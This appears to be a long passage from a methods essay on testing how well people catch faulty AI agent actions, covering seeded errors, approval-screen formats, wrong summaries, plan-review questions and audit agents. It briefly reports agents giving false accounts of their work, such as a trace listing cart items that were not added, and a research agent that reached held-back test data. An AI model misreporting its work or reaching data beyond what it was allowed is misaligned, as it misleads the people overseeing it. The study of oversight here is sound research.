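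An altered step may also contradict later steps. Suppose the experimenters change a total from $4,310 to $4,130 in step 6, but the agent still writes $4,310 in its email in step 9. A reviewer can catch the error by noticing that the numbers differ, without opening an invoice. Many of the errors in the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues are contradictions like this. One edited abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies while the rest of the paper still has 14. Such errors fairly test whether a reviewer checks for consistency, but an agent that misreads a total will usually carry the wrong figure through to the end. Experimenters can avoid such contradictions by letting the agent continue from the altered step and recording what it does, though it may notice the error and correct it.

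In the teaching-video study, the judge's explanation could clash with the planted score. A low score beside a paragraph of praise would be easy to spot. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they rewrote the explanations to match the planted scores, so it is hard to know how much of the 44% came from such mismatches.

Planting one error per case makes the result easier to interpret, because when there are several, finding one may lead a reviewer to search harder or to stop looking. Zubeldia and colleagues put four errors into each altered paper and checked whether a blatant error distracted the AI reviewers from the others. The severity of the other errors had no measurable effect. But because every altered paper had four errors, they couldn't test whether the presence of other errors makes a difference. That would have taken 12 altered copies of each paper instead of three, which they couldn't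 afford. People may also react differently from AI reviewers.

Cases assumed to be sound can also contain errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers without first checking the papers for existing flaws, so he couldn't tell which of the AI reviewers' other objections were justified. Dong and colleagues checked their unaltered scores and excluded six because the judge's score was far from correct.

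The results of such checks depend on who does them. One of the teaching videos placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, but it happens earlier. The AI judge spotted this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. If the researchers had taken the experts' average as the truth, they might have counted the judge's justified criticism as an error. For agent cases, the people who check the sound runs should preferably have tools to recalculate totals and compare files.

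The hardest problem to fix is that the planted errors may be unlike the ones agents make. Litvak distinguishes between planted errors that differ from real errors of their kind and realistic errors that come in the wrong proportions. More realistic editing helps with the first problem. For the second, he suggests weighting the results by how often each kind of error occurs in a random sample of real papers, though experts would have to code the errors reliably to get those frequencies. An experimenter with access to the agent could run it on, say, 200 ordinary tasks, have experts classify its mistakes, and use each kind's share of the total in the formula above. This works only for kinds of error that the experts can find.

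### Building and piloting twelve pairs

Suppose the experimenters want 12 matched pairs. They write two for each of the six kinds of error, one with the evidence on the screen and one with it a click away, and keep the amounts at stake similar. In the wrong-value pair with the evidence a click away, the agent asks in both versions for approval to pay the same supplier $5,400 and attaches an invoice. The invoice is for $5,400 in the sound version and $4,500 in the faulty one.

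Nobody should see both versions of a pair, because comparing them would reveal the error. The experimenters recruit 20 people for a pilot, who won't take part in the main study. Ten of them see the faulty version of six pairs and the sound version of the other six, and the other ten see the reverse. Each version then gets ten decisions. The invented results below show how many of the ten people rejected each faulty case:

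| Kind of error | Evidence on the screen | Evidence one click away |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong target | 10 | 5 |
| Omitted step | 3 | 0 |
| Unsupported assumption | 4 | 2 |
| Excess action | 10 | 8 |
| False report | 7 | 1 |

The reviewers caught 66 of 120, or 55%. Everyone caught three of the errors, and no one caught one of them. Experimenters often remove such errors because they can't help show that one explanation format works better than another. Without these four errors, the catch rate falls to 36 of 80, or 45%, although the reviewers are as good as before. If three errors had been missed by everyone and one caught by everyone, removing those four would have tended to raise the rate.

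Removing errors distorts comparisons between errors even more. In the full set, people caught 73% of the errors whose evidence was on the screen and 37% of those whose evidence was a click away. In the reduced set, they caught 47% and 44%. The effect of having to click almost disappeared because the experimenters had removed the three easiest errors with evidence on the screen and the hardest one with evidence a click away.

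Whether to remove cases therefore depends on the purpose. When comparing explanation formats, the experimenters can remove a pair if everyone or no one catches the error under every format in the pilot. The result must hold for every format because an error that no one catches in a short prompt may be obvious in a fuller one, and the study should measure that difference. When estimating how many errors reviewers stop, the experimenters should keep all the valid cases. Either way, they should publish the pilot results for any pairs they remove. Ten people are also too few to show that an error is impossible to catch. Even if 26% of all reviewers would catch it, there is about a 5% chance that none of the ten would.

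Before removing an error that no one caught, the experimenters should make sure the evidence is there. If it is, the case may be among the most valuable in the set. In Litvak's benchmark, all seven errors that no AI reviewer found were omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper. If an error is too easy, it is often better to rewrite it than to remove it. Litvak's first set was so basic that the AI models found nearly everything, and he had to revise it several times.

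Severity labels assigned in advance can't replace a pilot, because they may not match how hard the errors are to find. Zubeldia and colleagues labelled their errors subtle, clear or blatant, but among general errors in machine-learning papers, the AI reviewers found 71% of the subtle ones and only 45% of the clear ones. The subtle errors were things like typos, which are easy to spot, while the clear ones included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results.

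Experimenters should check the sound versions just as carefully. If seven of the ten people reject a supposedly sound payment request, the most likely explanations are an ambiguous instruction or a natural error that the experimenters overlooked. They should ask those seven for their reasons before using the case to measure false rejections.

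## Comparing what an approval prompt shows

Experimenters can use their finished cases to compare explanation formats, the different ways of presenting an agent's action to the reviewer. Suppose an office replaces its short approval prompt with a fuller screen, and reviewers then stop more of the faulty requests. The improvement could come from a better layout or from the facts the new screen adds, such as where an attached file came from. If the added facts explain it, a plain list of the agent's steps would be equally effective, but if the layout does, the office needs software that picks out the right steps and connects them.

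Experimenters can add a control group that sees the same facts as the prompt being tested, but in a plainer arrangement. Hossain and colleagues call this an evidence-matched control. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) helps explain its logic by comparing people with an ideal reader who extracts everything useful from a display. An ideal reader would do equally well with two screens that contain the same facts, so if real people do better with one of them, it is because they used more of those facts.

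Experimenters can also do the reverse, keeping the new layout but removing the added fact. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes such a control, though its reviewers were AI models checking the work of coding agents. When the researchers added a section naming what the agent had left out, the share of 15 artificial omissions caught rose from 53% to 100% for GPT-4.1 and from 7% to 100% for the much weaker Llama-8B. A test with an empty section showed that the gain came from naming the omission, not from the format. The researchers already knew about the omissions because they had created them, but a real approval screen would need software to detect what an agent had left out.

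### Four versions of the invoice request

Hossain and colleagues assigned 20 of their 80 volunteers to each of four interfaces. After two practice cases, everyone decided on 12 requests, six faulty and six sound, from office tasks such as email, shared documents and purchasing. The interfaces form what the researchers call an information ladder:

| Interface | What the reviewer sees when the agent asks to send report.csv |
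|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action |
| Detailed prompt | Also the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient |
| Chronological log | Also the user's instruction to send summary totals only, and all the recorded steps in order |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated |

The consequence view, which the researchers named the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's instruction at the top. The file's history and the exact details of the email appear below it. Directly above the decision buttons, the reviewer reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the approved auditor. The screen highlights the two steps behind this statement, and the reviewer can open them. The view doesn't label the request a violation, because a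 verdict would add a fact that isn't in the log.

The two screens arguably don't contain quite the same information, since highlighting two steps out of as many as 12 shows the reviewer which ones matter. An ideal reader could work that out from the log, so the highlighting can fairly be counted as arrangement. But unlike a simple change of layout, it requires software to choose the steps, and the software can choose the wrong ones.

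The faulty requests were either local or cumulative violations. In a local violation, the request itself contains the evidence, as when the agent asks to send a file to someone the user has ruled out. In a cumulative violation, the request looks harmless until the reviewer relates it to earlier steps. The report.csv request is cumulative, so the detailed prompt does little to help reviewers catch it.

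### What the facts and the arrangement contributed

| | Conventional prompt | Detailed prompt | Chronological log | Consequence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Sound requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension accuracy | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Each group decided on 120 faulty requests. People approved 66 of them with the conventional prompt and 29 with the consequence view. Adding facts, which is all the log does, accounts for 27 of the 37 fewer approvals, and rearranging those facts accounts for the other ten.

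It is less clear which facts helped. Showing the exact details of the action prevented 14 approvals. Adding the user's instruction and the agent's history at the same time prevented another 13. A fifth group that saw the instruction without the history would have shown how much the instruction helped by itself.

The ten approvals attributed to the arrangement may be due to chance. Each group's 120 decisions on faulty requests came from only 20 people, some of whom approve more readily than others, and some scenarios are harder than others. After allowing for this, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between 19.7 points fewer and 3.8 points more (the 95% credible interval), so the benefit could be large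 or there could be none. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and don't say whether they assigned people to the interfaces at random.

People also rejected more sound requests as the screens showed more, from 10 of 120 with the conventional prompt to 17 with the consequence view. Some of the drop in unsafe approvals may therefore have come from people being more willing to reject any request. Rejections of sound requests rose only from 15 with the log to 17 with the consequence view, but the interval for this difference is also wide, and Hossain and colleagues say they can't rule out that sound approvals fell by more than five points.

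Overall, people decided 77.5% of cases correctly with the log and 80.8% with the consequence view. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the requests were faulty, and an ideal reader should get 100% if the log settles every case. On that assumption, people got 55% of the way from guessing to perfect decisions with the log and 62% with the consequence view. The new arrangement added 3.3 percentage points, far less than either group could have gained by making full use of the facts in front of them.

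The evidence for a gain in speed is a little better. Decisions took about 5.4 seconds less with the consequence view than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). However, decisions with the consequence view still took twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and people found both fuller screens much more demanding. Speed also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

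The consequence view didn't help with faults that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen, though with only 30 decisions per screen, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The result is disappointing because reviewers would seem to need the most help with these faults. If the agent copies the raw rows into a spreadsheet, turns the spreadsheet into a document and attaches the document, a single sentence about the document's origin may leave out the step that matters. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of the file's history or a step-by-step derivation, but haven't tested either.

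### When the summary is wrong

Every summary in the experiment was correct. Hossain and colleagues themselves point out that a confident but wrong one could stop reviewers from checking.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students near the end of their degree used software to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software gave correct alerts for three patients, incorrect alerts for three and none for the rest. An incorrect alert warned against a safe medicine, and the software gave no alert for the unsafe one.

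| | Unsafe medicine missed | Safe medicine left out |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Incorrect alerts | 78% | 64% |

The students did worse with incorrect alerts than with no alerts, even though a standard drug reference was available on the screen. The researchers had told them that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect" and that they should always check the reference.

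Hossain and colleagues address this danger by linking every claim in a summary to the recorded steps behind it and marking where evidence is missing. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) supports the general idea, arguing that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify what an AI recommends. But two experiments on fact-checking suggest that linking to the evidence only partly solves the problem.

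The less encouraging study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who saw only the explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 43% for people who also saw the Wikipedia passages it cited and 54% for people who saw only the passages. People who had both took about as long as those who had only the passages, so they probably read the passages. With 16 people per group, these differences are uncertain. The test was also harsh, because checking meant reading up to ten paragraphs of nearly 200 words each, whereas a reviewer using the consequence view has two short steps to open.

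Checking was easier in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), where 208 participants could open two documents beside an AI system's verdict on a claim. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Among participants who saw no written explanation, 83% opened both documents, compared with 55% and 57% of those who saw one of two kinds of explanation. But the explanations didn't clearly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts, which was 36% of the time without an explanation and 32% and 39% with one. People who check less don't necessarily make more mistakes, at least when the evidence is on the same screen.

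Links can't help reviewers catch omissions from the record, because the summary and the linked steps both come from it. If the software failed to record the agent copying the raw rows, the summary would be wrong and the linked steps would appear to confirm it. A warning about missing evidence would help only if the software could detect that something was missing.

### How to test wrong summaries

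Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Experimenters could build one from the matched pairs they already have, using five versions of the statement above the buttons:

| Version | When the file holds raw rows | When the file holds only totals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "This file contains raw invoice rows" | "This file contains summary totals" |
| Wrong | "This file contains summary totals" | "This file contains raw invoice rows" |
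| Gap hidden | "The agent created this file today" | "The agent created this file today" |
| Gap shown | "The source of this file is unknown" | "The source of this file is unknown" |
| No summary | Log only | Log only |

In the main test, the log should be accurate and reviewers should be able to open report.csv itself, just as the medical students could consult the drug reference. Otherwise nobody could catch a wrong summary. In a separate set of cases, experimenters could remove the copying step from the log to see whether reviewers open the file.

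As in the pilot, each reviewer should see a case only once, with the versions rotated across reviewers. Si and colleagues couldn't do this because the wrong explanations were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which happened on harder claims. People without any help got 49% of those claims right, compared with 61% of the others. Some of the poor results with wrong explanations may therefore have come from the harder claims.

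Experimenters should also test false reassurance and false alarms in separate cases. Lyell and colleagues put both in the same case, so the warning about a safe medicine may have distracted students from the unsafe one.

Wrong summaries should be fairly rare and follow a series of correct ones, because reviewers who often see wrong summaries will soon learn to ignore all summaries. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that built trust this way. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct.

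If the screen also shows a verdict, such as "allowed", another group should see the wrong verdict without the summary. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with this control, in which 1,192 people rated how much they believed news headlines. Some saw only a false verdict on each headline, and others saw the same verdict with an explanation, so the researchers could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict.

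Summaries can also be wrong to different degrees. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted an artificial classifier's decisions from highlighted parts of a graph. The highlighting was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Judging a request to send a file is a very different task, but an experimenter could compare a summary that gets a minor detail wrong with one that misstates the file's contents.

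The software should record which steps and files each reviewer opens. Experimenters can also ask after each decision what the relevant file contained, because Lyell and colleagues note that in earlier studies some people followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. A reviewer who never opened the file relied on the summary, while one who opened it and still answers wrongly misread the evidence or didn't take it in.

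Ending the experiment with a few cases without summaries would show whether the summaries have lasting effects. In Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues' *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), people classified architectural styles with an AI system's help. According to Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations also made the participants worse at the task when they later did it alone.

The results would show how often summaries can be wrong before reviewers would be better off with the plain log. Summaries raise the catch rate only if

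share of faulty cases with a wrong summary < (*R* − *L*) / (*R* − *W*)

where *R* is the catch rate with correct summaries, *L* the catch rate with the log alone and *W* the catch rate with wrong summaries. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, *R* was 75.8% and *L* was 67.5%. Nobody has measured *W* for this screen. If it were 22%, as it was for the medical students with incorrect alerts, summaries would help as long as fewer than about 16% of the faulty cases had a wrong one.

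The software that Hossain and colleagues built to supply the summaries might meet that limit. In a separate test, it wrongly passed seven of 120 faulty requests, or about 6%, and marked another six as unknown. But the test used complete records of what the agent had done, which real systems may not provide. The limit is also only as reliable as the 8.3-point advantage it is based on. If the true advantage is zero, any wrong summary that makes reviewers miss a fault leaves them worse off than with the log.

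## Testing explanations of plans and finished runs

An approval prompt concerns one action, but a plan has several steps and the trace of a finished run may have dozens. Few reviewers will read everything, so designers must choose what to show them. Researchers have tried questions about the plan, flowcharts, checklists and a second AI that answers questions about the run. Some of these aids changed how reviewers felt about their decisions more than how many errors they caught.

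### Questions about a plan

Doctors and pilots use checklists to make themselves think before they act. Designers of AI tools have borrowed the idea by making reviewers answer a question about the AI's work before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions on people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks.

The researchers recruited 214 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person reviewed five pieces of work, such as an analysis of product reviews or a tidied-up version of a city council's minutes. For each piece, the screen showed the source text, the AI's plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed the plan.

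The researchers planted each error by telling GPT-4o, the model that wrote the plans, to make a particular kind of mistake, and then checked the result by hand. The plan for the product reviews contained a wrong step, the plan for the minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article contained irrelevant steps. The other two plans were sound. Each error carried over into the draft. Having the model write the mistake avoids a change of style that could reveal it, but the experimenters have to check that the model made only the mistake they asked for.

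Everyone first rated how ready the work was. What they did next depended on their group:

| Group | People | Task before the final judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Pick a step and say what the AI had assumed |
| What if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

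They then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors. Anyone who accepted faulty work counted as relying too much on the AI, so the paper's "overreliance rate" is the same as the miss rate.

Suppose the plan for the invoice task includes the step "add up each supplier's invoices". A reviewer who has to say what this step assumes may realise that it ignores credit notes. But a reviewer who chooses which step to examine may pick a different one, and can't pick the deduction of credit notes because the plan omits it.

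People who answered the assumptions question missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. Judging by the published effect size, the gap was at most about 20 percentage points. It was the only reliable difference in misses between groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. But none of the groups with questions differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so it is unclear whether the assumptions question helped or the what-if question did harm.

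Even the one seemingly reliable difference is uncertain. The test seems to have treated all 285 decisions by the 95 people in the two groups as independent, although each person made three of them. Dropout may also have distorted the result. The researchers assigned participants to the four groups in turn, so the groups must have started at almost the same size. But 60 people finished in the group without a question and only 45 in the assumptions group, so at least 23% of those assigned to the assumptions question must have left. If the less patient people left, those who remained would have been more careful even without the question.

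The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, estimates that people judged 33% of cases correctly after the assumptions question, 42% after both questions, 52% with no question and 58% after the what-if question. This is the exact reverse of the unadjusted order, but Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent. The second analysis also reverses which tasks were hard, so Ghosh and colleagues may have accidentally counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, people may have judged more accurately after the assumptions question than with no question after all. Anyone thinking of using the assumptions question should wait for a corrected analysis or a repeat of the experiment.

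Ghosh and colleagues make no claims about which kinds of error are easier to detect. Each kind appeared in only one task, so a low catch rate for the missing step might be due to the tedium of reading council minutes. To separate the effect of the error from that of the task, experimenters could plant each of the three kinds of error in each of the three tasks, making nine faulty versions. Each reviewer would see every task once, with a different kind of error each time, and the researchers would rotate the combinations across reviewers.

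The reviewers could also see the finished draft, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people approve a plan before an agent starts work. In a separate interview study with 12 people, four read the plan first, five started with the draft, and three used the plan only for reference. The questions led some of them to look at steps they had skipped. A test of plan approval would have to withhold the draft, and reviewers might then read the plan more carefully because they would have nothing else to judge.

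### Letting people change the plan

Reviewers can often edit a plan as well as approve or reject it. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied the effects of such edits in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage.

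People could repair a poor plan and correct errors while the agent carried it out, and the agent then did better at the task. But in some tasks their involvement made the plan worse. It also increased their mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions.

Involvement also did not help people trust the agent's correct results and distrust its incorrect ones. According to He and colleagues, plausible plans may have misled people into trusting an agent that had made a mistake.

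The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. The balance between plans that people repair and plans that they damage is therefore unlikely to hold for current agents, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves people less to repair but just as many chances to spoil a good plan. The findings about people are more likely to last. Checking each step will probably remain tiring, and newer models may write faulty plans that are even more plausible.

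In a seeded-error experiment that lets reviewers edit plans, researchers should score the edited plan. A reviewer may sense that something is wrong with a faulty plan but change the wrong step, or may turn a sound plan into a faulty one. If the researchers recorded only that the reviewer had intervened, they would count the first case as a catch and the second as just a false rejection, although the agent would carry out a faulty plan in both.

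### Small errors in a long trace

Reviewers of a finished run don't have to guess how a plan will turn out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined how well people judge finished work in three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The researchers used the agent's natural errors instead of planting any.

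In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work however they liked. They could read its plan, a description of each action and summaries of groups of actions, or look through screenshots. Among runs that didn't break down or run out of time, people ended up with a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

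The errors were small but changed the outcome. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them then found the right answer.

These figures measure how well the person and the agent did together. They aren't catch rates, because different people's agents made different mistakes, and a person could catch an error without managing to fix it.

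Nine of the 12 participants found the text, plans or screenshots too long, too repetitive or hard to follow. Some also had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which seemed to her or him to defeat the purpose, but then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays of finished runs. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers to factual questions were right. The full trace was available beside each display.

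| Display | What it emphasises | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citations | The reasons for the answer, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Checklist | What a right answer requires and what the agent assumed | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The checklist looks much better than the flowchart, but the figures for wrong answers come from only 23 judgements per display, of which 15 were correct with the checklist and nine with the flowchart. Each display also had its own three questions, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. One wrong answer shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong files for the dog genome, while one shown with the checklist was a list of five gyms near a museum, three of which didn't belong on the list.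 People might find the genome error harder to spot than the gym error whatever the display.

The scoring was also slightly uneven. Participants could say they had insufficient information. The researchers came to accept this response as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two wrong answers shown with each of the other displays. Rotating the same runs through all three displays would solve both problems.

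Eight of the participants also ranked the displays by how much they expected each one to help with checking. On average, they ranked the original full trace first and the flowchart last. In the first study, people using a similar trace had missed many errors, so these rankings are a poor substitute for a measured catch rate.

### Why a wrong answer can look right

Six of the 12 participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see this as a main reason for misplaced trust.

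Correct steps don't guarantee a correct result, because an agent can take all the right steps and still carry out one of them badly. For example, it can open the right web page and misread the price. A flowchart that includes the step "check the ticket price" looks the same whether or not the agent read the price correctly, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with flowcharts. This explanation also fits what He and colleagues suspected about plausible plans.

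But looking at the process also helped people, so hiding it would make some errors harder to find. One question asked for hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant caught the error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. Some participants also had trouble with the checklist because they couldn't see how its items fitted into the run.

The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is people's own accounts of their decisions, and people may give a reason they didn't use. Experimenters could test it with two versions of a trace in which the agent misreads the same invoice and reports the same wrong total. In one version the agent works through the invoices in order, and in the other it jumps around and opens irrelevant files. If reviewers approve the wrong total more often when the rest of the work is orderly, they are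 probably treating the process as evidence for the result. The experimenters would also need to show reviewers both versions with the correct total, to check whether an orderly trace makes people approve more of everything.

### A faster display that left reviewers more confident

The third study tested a display that combined the checklist with the full trace. The display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged two sets of four answers, one set with this display and the other with an ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers varied which set went with which display across participants, so this comparison avoids the second study's problem of unequal tasks.

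One can work out the number of rejections from the averages in the paper:

| | Ordinary trace | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all decisions | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time, errors caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence (1–7), errors caught | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence (1–7), errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 |
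| Confidence (1–7), right answers approved | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The paper reports these differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the individual values spread. It includes a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate such gaps:

*g* ≈ (difference between the averages / standard deviation) × (1 − 3 / (4 × *df* − 1))

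Here *df* is the number of decisions in the two groups minus two. When people caught an error, they took 41.2 seconds less with the combined display, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. Dividing −41.2 by 61.7 gives −0.67. With 13 catches for each display, *df* is 24 and the correction multiplies the result by 0.97, so *g* is −0.65. By convention, researchers call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

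The 95% confidence interval for this medium-sized gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the display may have made no difference to speed. The estimate also covers only the errors people caught. Over all decisions, the saving was about 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29).

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (the paper reports *g* = 0.18), but people caught the same number of errors with each display. The whole gain came from two fewer false rejections.

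More worrying, when people missed an error, they were more confident in their decision with the combined display than with the ordinary trace (*g* = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the ordinary trace, they were much less confident when they wrongly approved an answer (3.64) than when they rightly approved one (5.05). An office could use that difference by sending every hesitant approval to a second reviewer. With the combined display, confidence was about the same for wrong approvals (4.82) and right ones (4.71), so hesitation was no longer a warning sign.

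There were only 11 missed errors with each display, and the interval barely excludes zero, so another study might find a much smaller effect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised confidence, which is a likely explanation for the effect. The researchers made the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Experimenters could test whether the ticks raise confidence by showing the same checklist with and without them.

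People also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 checked calculations, and several participants confirmed one part of the work but missed an error in another. A display that makes some checks easier may make reviewers think they were thorough when they haven't looked at the faulty step. Experimenters could test this by planting some errors in the arithmetic and others in the choice of source, since a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic won't notice that the agent used the wrong price list.

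### When "good enough" changes during the task

A reviewer who approves a faulty result may have seen the fault and decided it didn't matter. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six relevant tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". Several others changed what they wanted after seeing some of the results, for example by adding dishes once they had read the menu or asking for a different format.

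The aquarium task was ambiguous in another way. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average, highest or weekend price, none of which is obviously wrong. The researchers adjusted the standard to match what each participant had asked for, which is fair to the participants but makes their results hard to compare.

For the later studies, the researchers used questions with fixed answers, which made scoring easier but left out much of what real users do. Experimenters who seed errors have to make a similar choice. If they let reviewers relax the standard, as users can, they should ask after each approval whether the reviewer noticed anything wrong. Someone who answers "one recipe is missing, but I don't need it" found the fault, and counting that approval as a miss would underestimate how well the display worked.

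### A review procedure and an audit agent

Another approach is to give reviewers a procedure. In the US Army's after-action review, a unit goes through what should have happened, what did happen and why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), adapted it for people assessing an AI that played a game. People who followed the procedure were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular bug as people who didn't, and more of what they reported was correct. The participants knew the kind of game, and the AI wasn't a present-day agent with a long written trace, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. The procedure could still help people review agents, because a reviewer who writes down what should happen before reading the trace may be less easily reassured by a process that looks reasonable.

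Reviewers can also have another AI do much of the searching. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an agent for scientific research that saves every query, report and version of its code. A separate "audit agent" can search these records. A scientist can ask it why the research agent ran an analysis or what evidence supports a claim, or ask it to reproduce a result.

To test the audit agent, the researchers inserted errors into the research agent's claims. Working alone, the audit agent achieved an F1 score of 96.5%. This score combines the share of planted errors that it found with the share of its reports that were correct, and a score this high requires both to be at least 93%. The audit agent also found an error that the researchers had not planted. The research agent had gained access to data held back for the final test. The researchers traced this to a particular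 round, restored the version saved before it, blocked the access and repeated the work.

In a study with people, the share of reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high for participants who could use the audit agent as for those with only the paper and the code. Queen and colleagues also report that scientists working with audit agents identified 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work manually.

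These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since 14 errors against 1 and 140 against 10 give the same ratio but are very different results. The first ratio also doesn't compare catch rates, because a reviewer who reports only one finding, and is right about it, scores 100% on that measure even after missing every other error.

The two groups also had different evidence, because the audit agent could search records that the other group didn't have. To match the evidence, a control group would get the same records without the audit agent. The experiment should also measure how well the audit agent does alone, since a person who only repeats its answers adds nothing.

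The experimenters should also include cases where the audit agent is wrong, because reviewers might stop looking once it labels a faulty run as fine. The after-action review avoids this danger because the reviewer does the searching, but it takes the reviewer's time on every case, including the sound ones.

### What a comparison of formats should record

Experimenters who compare explanation formats should record at least five things for each decision:

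| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Catches | Count rejections of faulty cases and ask what was wrong, to see whether the reviewer found the planted error |
| False rejections | Count rejections of the sound versions of the same cases |
| Time | Time every decision, including those in which the reviewer missed the error |
| Confidence | Ask for a rating after each decision, before revealing whether it was right |
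| Evidence opened | Log which steps, screenshots, files and outside pages the reviewer looked at |

Experimenters should report the average review time for all faulty cases as well as for the errors people caught. Suppose a new format helps reviewers find easy errors in a minute but makes them spend ten minutes looking for hard ones they never find. The average time for caught errors would fall even though reviewing had become slower. The time spent on sound cases matters even more in an office where most of the agent's work is sound.

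A format may make people more confident about everything, so experimenters should compare reviewers' confidence when they miss an error with their confidence when they correctly approve something, as in the third Magentic-UI study. They should also expect few missed errors. If 20 reviewers judge six faulty cases each and catch 90% of them, there will be only 12 misses in total, mostly on the hardest cases. Including a few errors that people often missed under every format in the pilot would provide more misses to compare.

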